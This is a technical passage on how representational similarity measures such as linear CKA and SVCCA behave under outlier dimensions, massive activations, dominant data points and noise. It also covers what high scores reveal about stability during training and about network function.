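SVCCA seems safer here only while the first direction's share of the variance stays below the truncation threshold. If that direction's eigenvalue is 9,901 at both checkpoints, it carries 99.01% of the variance, and SVCCA discards the other 99 directions. CKA and SVCCA are then both about 1, although those 99 directions have changed. Under the 99% rule in Raghu and colleagues' appendix, SVCCA would still be about 0.01.

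The participation ratio gives some warning of this. It estimates how many directions effectively share the variance:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

It would be 100 if all the directions had equal variance, but it is 3.9 in the first version of the example and 1.02 in the second.

A spectrum that drops straight from 100 to 1 is artificial. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) used a smoother one, on synthetic data whose $i$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $1/i^2$. The experiment deleted the largest components one after another and compared what was left with the original.

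| Largest components removed | Linear CKA | Debiased CKA | Procrustes similarity (1 is a perfect match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.262 | 0.389 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.118 | 0.238 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.012 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 0.016 | −0.027 | 0.055 |

The first drop follows from the eigenvalue formula, because CKA depends on squared eigenvalues. With this spectrum, the first component carries about 61% of the variance but 92% of the sum of squared eigenvalues. If we instead kept only the first component, CKA with the original would be 0.96.

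A similarity score should fall when 61% of the variance disappears, so the drop from 1 to 0.27 isn't a fault in itself. The 0.96 is more worrying for studies of training, because everything outside one component could vanish and the layer would still look stable. These data are synthetic, though, and trained networks may have flatter spectra. For another test, Raju chose eigenvalues proportional to $1/i^{1.5}$ to match the late layers of trained networks. With those eigenvalues, the same formula gives a CKA of about 0.41 after the first component is removed.

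### Outliers in language models

Some language models are closer to the extreme example than to the smooth one. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined four models with 12 layers and 768 neurons per layer, including BERT and GPT-2. In the later layers, one to five neurons mostly determined the cosine similarity between two tokens' activations. When they removed a single neuron from layer 11 of BERT, the similarities computed from the other 767 explained only about 5% of the variation in the original similarities.

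A large constant offset in one neuron inflates cosine similarity but doesn't affect CKA, which centres each neuron's activations first. But Timkey and van Schijndel found that neurons with such offsets, which they call "rogue dimensions", also vary far more than other neurons, and centring doesn't remove that variation.

A neuron like this, with large values on many tokens, is an outlier dimension. Massive activations are a related but separate phenomenon, in which a few neurons take enormous values on a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports up to four of them among about 40,000 activations in a layer of Llama 2 7B. The largest was about 2,600, while the median activation was 0.2. They always occurred in the same two neurons, on the first token of the text and on the first full stop or line break. Going by the reported magnitudes,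 those four activations make up more than 95% of the layer's sum of squares on a short text. The model also had ten outlier dimensions, none of which were the two neurons with massive activations.

Centring doesn't help much against massive activations if each row of the activation matrix is a token. The value hardly changes from one first token to the next, but it is absent from most other tokens, and that contrast counts as variance. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound on how strongly one large row dominates:

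$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value, $M$ is the squared length of the first token's row, and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the other rows. The factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other rows line up with the first. If a text has 2,000 tokens and the first row is 1,000 times as long as a typical one, $M$ is about 500 times $R$, and one direction accounts for at least 99.8% of the total squared length, $M + R$. The theorem applies to the matrix before centring, but centring changes little when one row in thousands is this large.

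They also tested the cause directly by removing what the first MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The variance was then no longer concentrated in one direction. Pythia 410M develops its massive activations in more than one stage, and they had to remove all the stages to get the full effect.

Models differ in how concentrated their variance is. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted the principal components needed to explain up to 95% of the variance in each layer. GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia needed very few in their middle layers and more again at the very end of the network. BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2 compressed their activations gradually, without a bottleneck. The largest activations reached about 8,000 in a small Qwen2.5 model but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

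The low figure for Llama seems to conflict with Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' finding of huge activations in Llama 3 8B, but the two studies may have sampled different tokens. Li and Subramani recorded activations only for words in a sentence, which would leave out a separate start-of-text marker. In a model run without such a marker, the first word is the first token and has the huge activation instead. If this explanation is right, the same layer can have a fairly even spectrum or an extremely uneven one, depending on whether the sample includes the first token of each text.

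The effect changes again when each text has one row. Cheng and colleagues used last-token activations in their study of logic training, so massive activations on first tokens didn't enter their scores directly. *PRISM* averages over all the tokens in a prompt. A constant activation of 2,500 on the first token would add 25 to the average for a 100-token prompt but 12.5 for a 200-token prompt, so the neuron's average would depend mostly on prompt length.

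### When an outlier appears during training

An outlier that is already present at both checkpoints pushes CKA towards 1, as in the 100-direction example. One that appears between them has the opposite effect. Suppose the earlier checkpoint has 100 directions with an eigenvalue of 1 each, and the later one has the same 100 directions except that the first has grown to 100. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{100 + 99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{10{,}099}} \approx 0.20.$$

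The layer has kept every pattern it had, and SVCCA is close to 1, but a CKA of 0.2 looks like wholesale change.

Once the outlier dominates, its further growth barely lowers CKA. If the first eigenvalue rises from 100 to 1,000 while the other directions stay the same, CKA is 0.996. If all 99 other directions are also replaced, CKA is 0.995, which would be hard to tell apart from 0.996 on a plot.

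Massive activations appear during training. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked them in nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they divided each layer's largest activation by its median. No model had massive activations at step 0. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model and about 3,200 in the largest.

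In the middle layers, the ratio rose quickly at first and then more slowly, and it was still rising at the last checkpoint. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it usually peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in two of these models, Pythia 410M and 6.9B, the variance becomes concentrated at around step 1,000, at the same time as the first token's activations become very large.

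For these two models, CKA between each checkpoint and the final one should therefore jump at around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, if it is computed on the residual stream with first tokens included. The representations would appear to stabilise very early, whatever the other directions did afterwards. This is a prediction from the formula, and it could be tested by computing the same curve with and without first tokens.

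The main evidence for early stabilisation is less vulnerable to this problem than it may seem, because Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured what each attention or MLP component adds to the residual stream, not the stream itself. A massive activation usually comes from one place. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces its sudden appearance to a single layer, after which its direction stays stable. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that in Pythia 160M it emerges in the early layers and passes through the rest of the network in the residual stream. Later components don't have to add it again, so their outputs needn't contain it. The averages of 0.7 and 0.8 that Diehl Martinez and colleagues reported for their largest model are also too low for one unchanging direction to have decided the score in every layer. Smaller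 outliers could still have raised those averages, and without the spectra we can't tell by how much.

Outliers can also distort the order in which layers seem to converge. The residual stream has no massive activation below the layer that creates it, so CKA there reflects many directions. Above that layer, the score may mostly reflect one direction that all the layers share, so those layers would appear to converge together. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in many vision transformers too, so a shared outlier might also explain the synchrony that Sharon and Dar saw. Repeating the comparison without the largest component would be an easy way to test this.

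### One data point out of ten thousand

The same problem can come from the rows. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when some data points move together. They take a centred activation matrix $X$ and divide its rows into a subset $S$, which stays in place, and the rest, which all move a distance $c$ in the same direction. Call the result $X_c$. As the distance grows, CKA between the two versions approaches

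$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\text{CKA}(X, X_c) = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{x}}_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lVert\mathbf{x}_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\text{PR}(X)}.$$

The share of points that stay in place is $\rho$. The first factor is 1 if half of them stay and close to 0 if very few do. The second factor is the squared distance from the centre of $S$, written $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_S$, to the overall mean, divided by the average squared distance of all the points from that mean. If $S$ is scattered evenly around the mean, this factor is near 0, and so is the limit. The last factor is the square root of the participation ratio, so the limit is higher when the original variance is spread over many directions.

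When the two groups are very far apart, almost all the variation in $X_c$ comes from which group each point belongs to. The limiting score therefore measures how strongly the original representation separated the two groups.

As a corollary, $S$ can be a single point. Moving all the other points one way is equivalent, after centring, to moving that one point the other way. Suppose there are 10,000 points, the chosen point was originally at a typical distance from the mean, and the participation ratio is 100. CKA then falls towards

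$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 1\times\sqrt{100} \approx 0.001,$$

although 9,999 of the 10,000 points haven't moved relative to one another. SVCCA isn't immune either. Once the outlier carries 99% of the variance in the changed table, the cut leaves only its direction. If the original table kept 100 directions, the best correlation with that one would typically be around 0.1.

CKA approaches these limits only when the point moves very far. With the variance spread equally over 100 directions, moving one of 10,000 points to ten times the typical distance from the mean leaves CKA at about 0.98. Moving it to a hundred times the typical distance lowers CKA to about 0.1.

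Davari and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They recorded the activations of the last layer before the output for 10,000 training images, then moved one image's activations and left the rest unchanged. They repeated this for ten images and averaged the scores. CKA eventually became very low, but only at a distance they acknowledge was "relatively high". Moving a whole class of images lowered the score at a much shorter distance. They moved the class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes, so one linear classifier still labelled over 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move, while CKA fell to 0.

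An ordinary photograph's representation is unlikely to be a hundred times as far from the mean as the others. In language models, however, the first token's representation can be that far away or much farther, so the single-outlier case is more relevant to them than to the network in the experiment. Davari and colleagues write that some of the changes they study won't occur in many applications and that they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, though they also retrained networks to produce CKA maps of their choosing.

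Dominant data points occur naturally in some image networks. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) examines CKA scores between every pair of layers in a network. When the network is large relative to its training data, these scores reveal big blocks of layers with very similar representations. The layers in a block share one principal component that explains much of their variance, so CKA between them is close to the squared cosine between their first principal components.

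A small group of images produced that component. In one residual network these images had blue backgrounds, and in an otherwise identical network trained from another seed they had white ones. When Nguyen and colleagues left the 10% most dominant images out of the comparison, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. They also replaced images with a single solid colour, and the background colour of the dominant images produced even larger activations than the original photographs. They used an unbiased CKA estimator throughout, which suggests that debiasing doesn't solve the problem.

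They also followed a 110-layer network over 300 epochs of training. The measured similarities between its layers changed little after epoch 20. But when they compared each layer with its own final state, the layers in the block still differed greatly from it, especially during the first half of training, and the dominant images kept changing. Comparisons within each checkpoint can therefore look settled while the layers continue to change, a possibility that Kapil and Upla's plots did not rule out.

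The low CKA scores against the final state have the same weakness as the high ones. If a few images determine the score, it will fall when a different few become dominant, even though the representations of all the other images might have changed much less. Nguyen and colleagues showed that the dominant component and its images changed, but this doesn't show how much the rest of the layer changed.

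Irrelevant noise can lower CKA even without outliers. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to train recurrent networks that solve a task differently from a reference network. They considered penalising high similarity to the reference, but realised that a network could avoid a CKA penalty by copying the reference solution and adding strong noise in unused dimensions.

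In Qian and Pehlevan's calculation, both networks contain the same $k$ useful directions, and the second also has strong random activity in many others. With $P$ inputs, CKA falls to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less. For 10 useful directions and 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.03, even though a linear map can recover the first network's activations perfectly from the second's. The reverse mapping fails because the first network has no information about the noise. Qian and Pehlevan note that CCA can avoid this problem. SVCCA avoids it only if its variance cutoff keeps the useful directions, and strong noise can cause them to be discarded.

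Training could produce the same effect if a layer already has the useful directions at an early checkpoint and later loses a lot of irrelevant variation. A rising CKA curve would then partly reflect the loss of that variation. So high CKA doesn't establish that most of a layer is stable, and a layer may keep its useful content even when CKA is low.

### Do large directions deserve the weight?

One could argue that none of this is a defect, because directions with more variance matter more to the network. Kornblith and colleagues chose CKA's weighting partly for this reason.

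Massive activations seem at first to support this reply. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%, and it could no longer predict text. Setting four ordinary activations to zero had no effect.

But when they fixed the four activations at their average values instead, accuracy was still 69% and perplexity hardly changed. The model relies on the values being present, but they don't have to vary with the content of the text. CKA is based on variation between rows, and the variation from a massive activation mostly separates the first token from the rest. That difference is important for how the model works, but it is much harder to justify letting it make up nearly all of a score meant to describe everything the layer represents.

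Timkey and van Schijndel ran a similar test for outlier dimensions that vary over many tokens. They set one neuron at a time to zero in the last four layers of each model and measured how much the predictions changed. The neurons that dominated cosine similarity didn't have a similarly dominant effect on the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in the final layer of BERT. This is indirect evidence about CKA, since they studied cosine similarity.

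Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever a layer's first principal component explained more than 20% of its variance. The blocks disappeared from the CKA maps, and accuracy didn't suffer. The networks therefore didn't need a dominant component to perform well, although those trained without one may have learned another way to perform the same function.

The reply is reasonable for networks whose spectrum falls gradually and whose large components carry information about the task. We can't assume it holds for every layer, because variance depends on the scale of a neuron's activations as well as their usefulness. Small components can matter too. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing them lowered a probe's accuracy but hardly changed CKA.

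### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for massive activations is to leave out the tokens that carry them, but these tokens depend on the model. According to Sun and colleagues, only the first token carries them in GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, so leaving it out removes very little data. In Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, punctuation and words such as "and" and "of" also carry them, and leaving out all of these could remove a sizeable part of the text. The score would also exclude a real change in training, since the tokens with massive activations attract much of the model's attention. This remedy also doesn't address outlier dimensions that are large on most tokens.

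Dropping the outlier neurons deals with both kinds. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that massive activations occupy fixed dimensions that depend little on the input, which makes the neurons easy to find in a finished model. During training, however, a neuron may become an outlier between the two checkpoints being compared, so researchers have to remove the same neurons from both. They also need a cutoff for what counts as an outlier, and they lose whatever else those neurons represent. If the large direction is spread over many neurons, dropping a few won't remove it. Researchers can instead remove the first principal component, which greatly weakened the blocks in Nguyen and colleagues' maps. But the first component can differ between checkpoints, in which case they remove a different direction from each table.

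Standardising divides each neuron's centred activations by their standard deviation, so every neuron has the same variance. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this made cosine similarities agree better with human judgments of word similarity. Standardising limits how much any single neuron can contribute, but it gives a neuron that barely varies the same weight as an informative one. It also makes the score depend on rotations of the activation space, because a rotation changes which neurons have high variance.

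Whitening, which gives all principal components equal variance, turns CKA into a form of CCA, so directions that are mostly noise count as much as any others.

Researchers could exclude dominant images, much as they can leave out tokens, but this would remove a share of the data. The dominant images differ between seeds and checkpoints, so researchers would have to exclude every image that dominates either side of a comparison. Because this selects images by how the network responds to them, the remaining sample would no longer represent the original dataset.

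Another option is to train models that don't develop massive activations. Sun and colleagues did this by adding explicit bias terms to the attention mechanism, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* mentions other changes to attention and normalisation. This requires training a new model, so it can't correct a score computed on existing Pythia checkpoints.

Reporting the spectrum at both checkpoints, or at least the participation ratio and the first component's share of the variance, takes almost no extra computation and shows readers how many directions could have decided the score. If the first component has 90% of the variance at both checkpoints, a second score computed without it would be informative too. Neither score is automatically the right one, because the second may give too much weight to noise, but a large gap between them would show that the claim of stability depends on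 one direction.

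## Does a high score mean the network still does the same thing?

A layer can change a great deal with little effect on its CKA score. That would be harmless if the changes the score missed made no difference to what the network can do. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) bases a test on this condition. A good measure must be sensitive to changes that affect function, and specific, meaning that it ignores changes that don't.

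Claims of early stability depend mainly on sensitivity. If CKA misses functional changes, we can't conclude from a curve close to 1 that a layer still does the same job. Specificity matters when a researcher takes a low score as a sign that something important has changed. Ding and colleagues tested linear CKA, Procrustes distance and three scores based on CCA, including PWCCA but not SVCCA, so their results apply to SVCCA only by analogy.

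### Deleting most of a layer

To test sensitivity, researchers deleted principal components from the 768-neuron last layer of a BERT model, starting with the smallest. At each stage, they trained a linear probe to classify sentences as positive or negative in sentiment. They set the threshold for a noticeable change at the average distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds. A measure counts as detecting the deletion once it puts the damaged layer further from the original than this threshold.

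| Measure | Components deleted before it registers a change | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe was right 80% of the time on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The CKA score showed nothing unusual until only about 23 components were left, and by then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This is consistent with CKA's heavy dependence on the largest directions.

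The thresholds depend on how large a drop in CKA counts as meaningful. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are probably more alike than two models with different seeds, so someone comparing checkpoints could reasonably treat a smaller drop as meaningful and would then detect the deletion after fewer components had been removed. Training also doesn't delete components in order of size, as this test does. Still, a layer can lose much of the information a probe could read from it while its CKA score stays within the range found between two equally good models.

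PWCCA has the opposite weakness. Ding and colleagues compared the layers of one BERT model with each other and with the layers of a second model trained from another seed, averaging over five such pairs. By PWCCA, layer 7 of the first model was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer in its own model. By CKA, it was closer to layer 7 of the second model than to layers 4 or 10 of its own. Procrustes distance was in between and could separate layers four or five apart.

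The seed is constant within a run, so PWCCA's failure matters less for a training curve than for comparisons between runs.

### Ranking representations by what they can do

Both tests rely on intuition, and the second assumes that the seed makes no important difference. Ding and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with an explicit measure of function. They collected a set of representations and took the most accurate one on some task as the reference, $A$. For every other representation $B$, they computed the gap in accuracy, $|f(A)-f(B)|$, and its distance from $A$, $d(A,B)$. They then computed the rank correlation between the gaps and the distances, which is 1 if both put the representations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

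| What varies | Function | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| BERT seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| BERT fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| BERT pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
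| BERT pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| ResNet training seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.041 | 0.060 | – |

All three measures did well when the representations came from different layers. This is a fairly easy test, because depth affects probe accuracy much more than the seed does. But CKA did best on it, so the deletion result doesn't mean CKA is insensitive to function in general.

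For the harder test, on misleading sentence pairs, Ding and colleagues used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model that other researchers had fine-tuned from different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary pairs, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs, which defeat simple word matching, ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures correlated moderately with these differences, even though Ding and colleagues computed them only from activations on ordinary pairs. So the seed does affect function, and some of PWCCA's apparent lack of specificity was a response to real differences.

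Every measure did badly in the last three rows. For the test with numbers, the correlations at most layers were too weak to distinguish from zero. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less between these models, or that two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one.

The averages over the language tests were 0.58 for Procrustes distance, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, too close to rank them. Later tests didn't settle the ranking. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues describe one in which Procrustes distance and CKA tracked function better than the CCA scores did, and another in which a newer measure, GULP, did better than CKA and the CCA scores.

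None of these tests compares checkpoints from a single run, though the fine-tuned copies come closest because they share all their pretraining. If CKA can only loosely order 100 models whose accuracy on misleading sentences ranges from 0 to 60%, a small difference in CKA between two checkpoints is weak evidence of how either would handle unusual inputs.

### High scores for untrained networks

Davari and colleagues asked whether a high score means that two networks have learned similar things. They trained one small convolutional network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and another on the same photographs with random labels, which it could only memorise, and left a third untrained. Averaged over five seeds, CKA between the first network and each of the other two was fairly high in the early layers.

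The filters in those layers, the small weight patterns that a convolutional layer slides across an image, looked drastically different in the three networks. This alone is weak evidence that the layers do different things, because two sets of filters can look nothing alike and still pick out the same directions, and CKA ignores such differences by design. Linear probes gave stronger evidence, showing that the features were not equally useful across the three networks.

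This result is a particular problem for bottom-up convergence, because it suggests that the first layer's high starting score in Sharon and Dar's ResNet was not unusual. Part of the reason is probably that two photographs that differ strongly in brightness or colour will still differ after passing through random filters, so the Gram matrix can keep much of its structure whatever the weights are.

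Something similar happens in language models. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems, and added two larger models as a check. Average CKA between pairs of models was 0.86 for untrained versions with random weights, but only 0.61 for the trained models. A score of 0.8 between two language models could therefore come mostly from the input text and the shared architecture.

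They also compared the layers before and after the point where a probe could first predict whether a model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after. The models seem to encode a problem in similar ways and then process it differently. CKA was also higher on problems that most of the models failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high score reflects a shared way of finding the answer.

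The pattern reversed in mathematics, though, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, and the gap was negligible for everyday common sense. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike.

They also report higher CKA when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when both gave the same answer (0.906). The number of problems used for each figure varied across model pairs, so CKA's upward bias on small samples may explain part of the gap.

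### Changing the score without changing the output

A network's output doesn't determine its representations, and a layer's representation doesn't determine the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved this for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function, where

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_2 W_1 \mathbf{x}.$$

As in the argument for CCA's invariance, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix $Q$, but it can change the CKA score. Braun and colleagues worked out the full set of weights that solve a given task equally well, and found enough freedom within it to arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant.

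The example with four pictures shows that a layer's similarity score and the network's output can each change without the other. One neuron separates cats from dogs with the values (3, 3, −3, −3), and another separates indoors from outdoors with (1, −1, 1, −1). Suppose the first neuron shrinks to a third of its size, the second triples, and the next layer's weights compensate. The output is the same and SVCCA is still 1, but CKA falls to 288 / 1,312, or 0.22. Now suppose the layer doesn't change, but the next layer uses the location neuron instead of the animal neuron. CKA and SVCCA are both 1 for the unchanged layer, yet the network now separates indoors from outdoors rather than cats from dogs. A researcher who plotted all the layers could see that change in later layers, so the danger is in judging the network's behaviour from one layer.

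Davari and colleagues showed that a trained network's CKA scores can be changed substantially with little loss of accuracy. They started with an image classifier that was 85.9% accurate and trained it further to keep its original outputs while matching a chosen map of CKA scores between its layers. They could make all the layers look alike (85.5% accuracy) or as different as possible (85.4%). They also produced maps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a sword, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. The largest drop, to 84.3%, came from making the layers dissimilar under a nonlinear version of CKA.

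In the network whose layers all looked alike, the representations of a group of images from one class had moved far away from the rest. Further training had caused this shift without being designed to, and had exploited the same weakness that the formula for moving data points describes.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried to get a group of models to learn different things by training them one after another and penalising each for high CKA with an earlier one. In small language models, the penalty made CKA between their representations low. But the gradients of the prediction task, which indicate how each example would change the layer, stayed as similar as they were without the penalty. Yunis concluded that the models' output behaviour was still very similar.

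That evidence is indirect. Yunis used CKA to compare the models' gradients instead of their predictions, so the argument relies on the score it calls into question. The group of models also did no better on unfamiliar text than a group trained without the penalty, which fits the conclusion but doesn't establish it. In image classifiers, the same penalty did change the gradients, and probe accuracy on a new set of images rose from 29.8% to 35.7%. Lowering CKA can evidently change what a network learns, but it doesn't always do so.

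### Equal accuracy after different histories

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, without optimising for CKA. Both networks in a pair had the same starting weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

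In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached at least 97% accuracy with a gap of no more than 0.2 percentage points. At that point, CKA averaged over two layers was only 0.86. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for longer, on all ten digits, average CKA fell from 0.85 after 10,000 steps to 0.81 after 50,000.

Linear probes on the two networks' final hidden layers were almost equally accurate when trained on 500 labelled examples per digit. With 50 examples per digit, probes on the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first were about 0.6 points more accurate. So both layers contained the information needed for the task, though it may have been slightly easier to extract from one of them.

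But networks with equal accuracy can still make different errors. After 10,000 steps, the two networks in a pair made errors on about 1.4% and 1.5% of images, and they disagreed on 2.7%. If Mutlu measured errors and disagreement on the same images, the two networks must have shared very few errors. The lower CKA scores may therefore reflect a real difference in behaviour that accuracy doesn't capture. In another comparison, Mutlu switched to an activation function that lets inactive neurons keep learning. Average CKA rose from 0.85 to 0.89, and disagreement fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. This is weak evidence because it comes from only five pairs, but it suggests that CKA can rise when networks behave more alike.

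The experiment also didn't compare networks with the same history but differently shuffled data, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the order of the digits. The result suggests that early training has a lasting effect, but it doesn't show that CKA measures large differences between networks that do exactly the same thing.

### What holds for an ordinary training run

Davari and colleagues don't expect every change they studied to occur in ordinary use, but they urge particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or inconsistent, as with models downloaded from the internet. Checkpoints from one training run are nearly the opposite case, because they come from a single known procedure and nobody has trained them to reach a chosen CKA score.

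Braun and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect ordinary training to behave better than the worst case. In their two-layer networks, solutions that withstand small random changes to the weights have much less freedom in how they represent the inputs. Their formulas imply that in these solutions, the hidden layer's Gram matrix $K_H$ depends only on the Gram matrix of the outputs, $K_{\hat{Y}}$:

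$$K_H = K_{\hat{Y}}^{1/2}.$$

The task then determines the representation, up to a rotation or reflection. Training methods that favour small weights could push networks towards such solutions. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise guarantees this, since both are compatible with almost arbitrary representations. Braun and colleagues found similar trade-offs in a small nonlinear network, but nobody has shown that the formula describes a large language model.

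The best experimental support for the defence comes from Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. For each pair, they measured how much of the variance in one layer's activations could be reconstructed from the other's, in both directions, and used the lower score. They also connected one network's layer to the rest of the other network through a small trained map and measured how much accuracy remained. As the reconstruction score approached 1, so did the probability of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy. But layers with low reconstruction scores also often worked well in each other's networks.

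When the reconstruction could use only a rotation and a uniform rescaling, CKA tracked this reconstruction score closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.94, compared with 0.65 for SVCCA. Almudévar and Ortega suspect that SVCCA's cutoff discards information that the reconstruction can still use. On this evidence, a CKA score very close to 1 is a reasonable sign that a layer still contains the information the task needs.

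However, the result doesn't extend to every layer. The comparison with CKA covered only simple fully connected networks, and none of the models tested was a transformer. CKA and the reconstruction score can also differ widely when one direction dominates. In the example where training keeps the largest of 100 directions and replaces the rest, CKA is 0.99. But that direction has only 100 of the layer's 199 units of variance, so the reconstruction score is $(100/199)^2$, or about 0.25, which is too low for a guarantee that covers only scores near 1.

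The sword-shaped maps, the elephant and the language models that Yunis penalised prove that a similarity score can fail to track what a network does. But in each case someone deliberately worked towards a particular representation or score. Nobody does this to the checkpoints of an ordinary training run, so these examples aren't evidence of how often the problem occurs there.

It doesn't apply to the high scores of untrained networks, which arise without any optimisation. It also doesn't explain why CKA predicted so little about unusual inputs in Ding and colleagues' benchmark, where the models differed only in their random seeds. The deletion test is a mixed case because researchers removed the components by hand, but small directions also change during ordinary training, even after performance has levelled off. Morcos and colleagues interpreted those directions as noise. That may well be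 right for the tasks they measured, but a level performance curve can't rule out changes in abilities that nobody tested.

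## How high must a score be to count as stable?

Researchers have used very different cut-offs for the same score. Diehl Martinez and colleagues counted a layer as converging early if its CKA with the final checkpoint reached 0.45. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied how instructions placed before a user's question change a language model's activations, and counted a layer as changed if CKA fell below 0.95. A layer with a CKA of 0.7 would count as stable under the first rule but changed under the second. Neither cut-off is wrong in itself, because the same score can mean different things in different comparisons.

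### CKA as an angle

Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred Gram matrices, so any score converts to an angle. The square of the score is the share of one Gram matrix's sum of squares that a rescaled copy of the other can reproduce.

| Linear CKA | Angle | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 98% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 90% |
| 0.80 | 37° | 64% |
| 0.70 | 46° | 49% |
| 0.45 | 63° | 20% |

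The averages of 0.8 and 0.7 for the largest Pythia model at 20% of training correspond to angles of about 37 and 46 degrees, which are hard to describe as stable. An SVCCA score can't be converted to a single angle this way, because it averages many canonical correlations, each of which is the cosine of its own angle.

A cosine is also nearly flat close to zero. For a small angle $\theta$ in radians,

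$$1-\cos\theta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2,$$

so when the angle halves, the gap between the score and 1 shrinks to a quarter. Usama and Chang derived the equivalent result for activations. They write the second activation matrix as the first plus a change $E$. The terms proportional to $E$ appear in both the numerator and the denominator of CKA and cancel, which leaves only squared and higher terms. They present this as robustness to small disturbances. In a study of training, the same property makes slow drift hard to notice.

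Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnDiff*, give a bound that puts numbers on this. Let $\varepsilon$ be the size of the difference between two centred Gram matrices, divided by the size of the first one. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, then

$$1-\text{CKA} \le 2\varepsilon^2.$$

One test for whether a language model was derived from another compares Gram matrices that describe how each model's attention shifts when one word of a prompt changes. These matrices don't describe layer activations, but the geometry is the same. For a model made by merging Llama 2 7B with others, the Gram matrix differed from the original's by 5.6%, and CKA was 0.9992. For Llemma, a mathematics model with a further 700 billion tokens of training, the difference was 17.7% and CKA was 0.9856. Reading 0.9856 as "1.4% changed" would understate that difference by a factor of about twelve.

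The cosine changes little near 0 degrees, which can also make a training curve look as if it is settling. Suppose the angle between a layer's Gram matrix and its final state falls at a constant speed from 90 degrees to 0. CKA is 0.71 halfway through the run and 0.87 after two thirds, so the last third adds only 0.13 even though the layer is still moving at the same speed. A plot of the angle would be a straight line. The flattening in CKA depends on the layer drifting steadily in one direction. If its changes at different steps are unrelated to each other, the squares of their sizes add up, rather than the sizes themselves, and CKA approaches 1 in roughly a straight line near the end.

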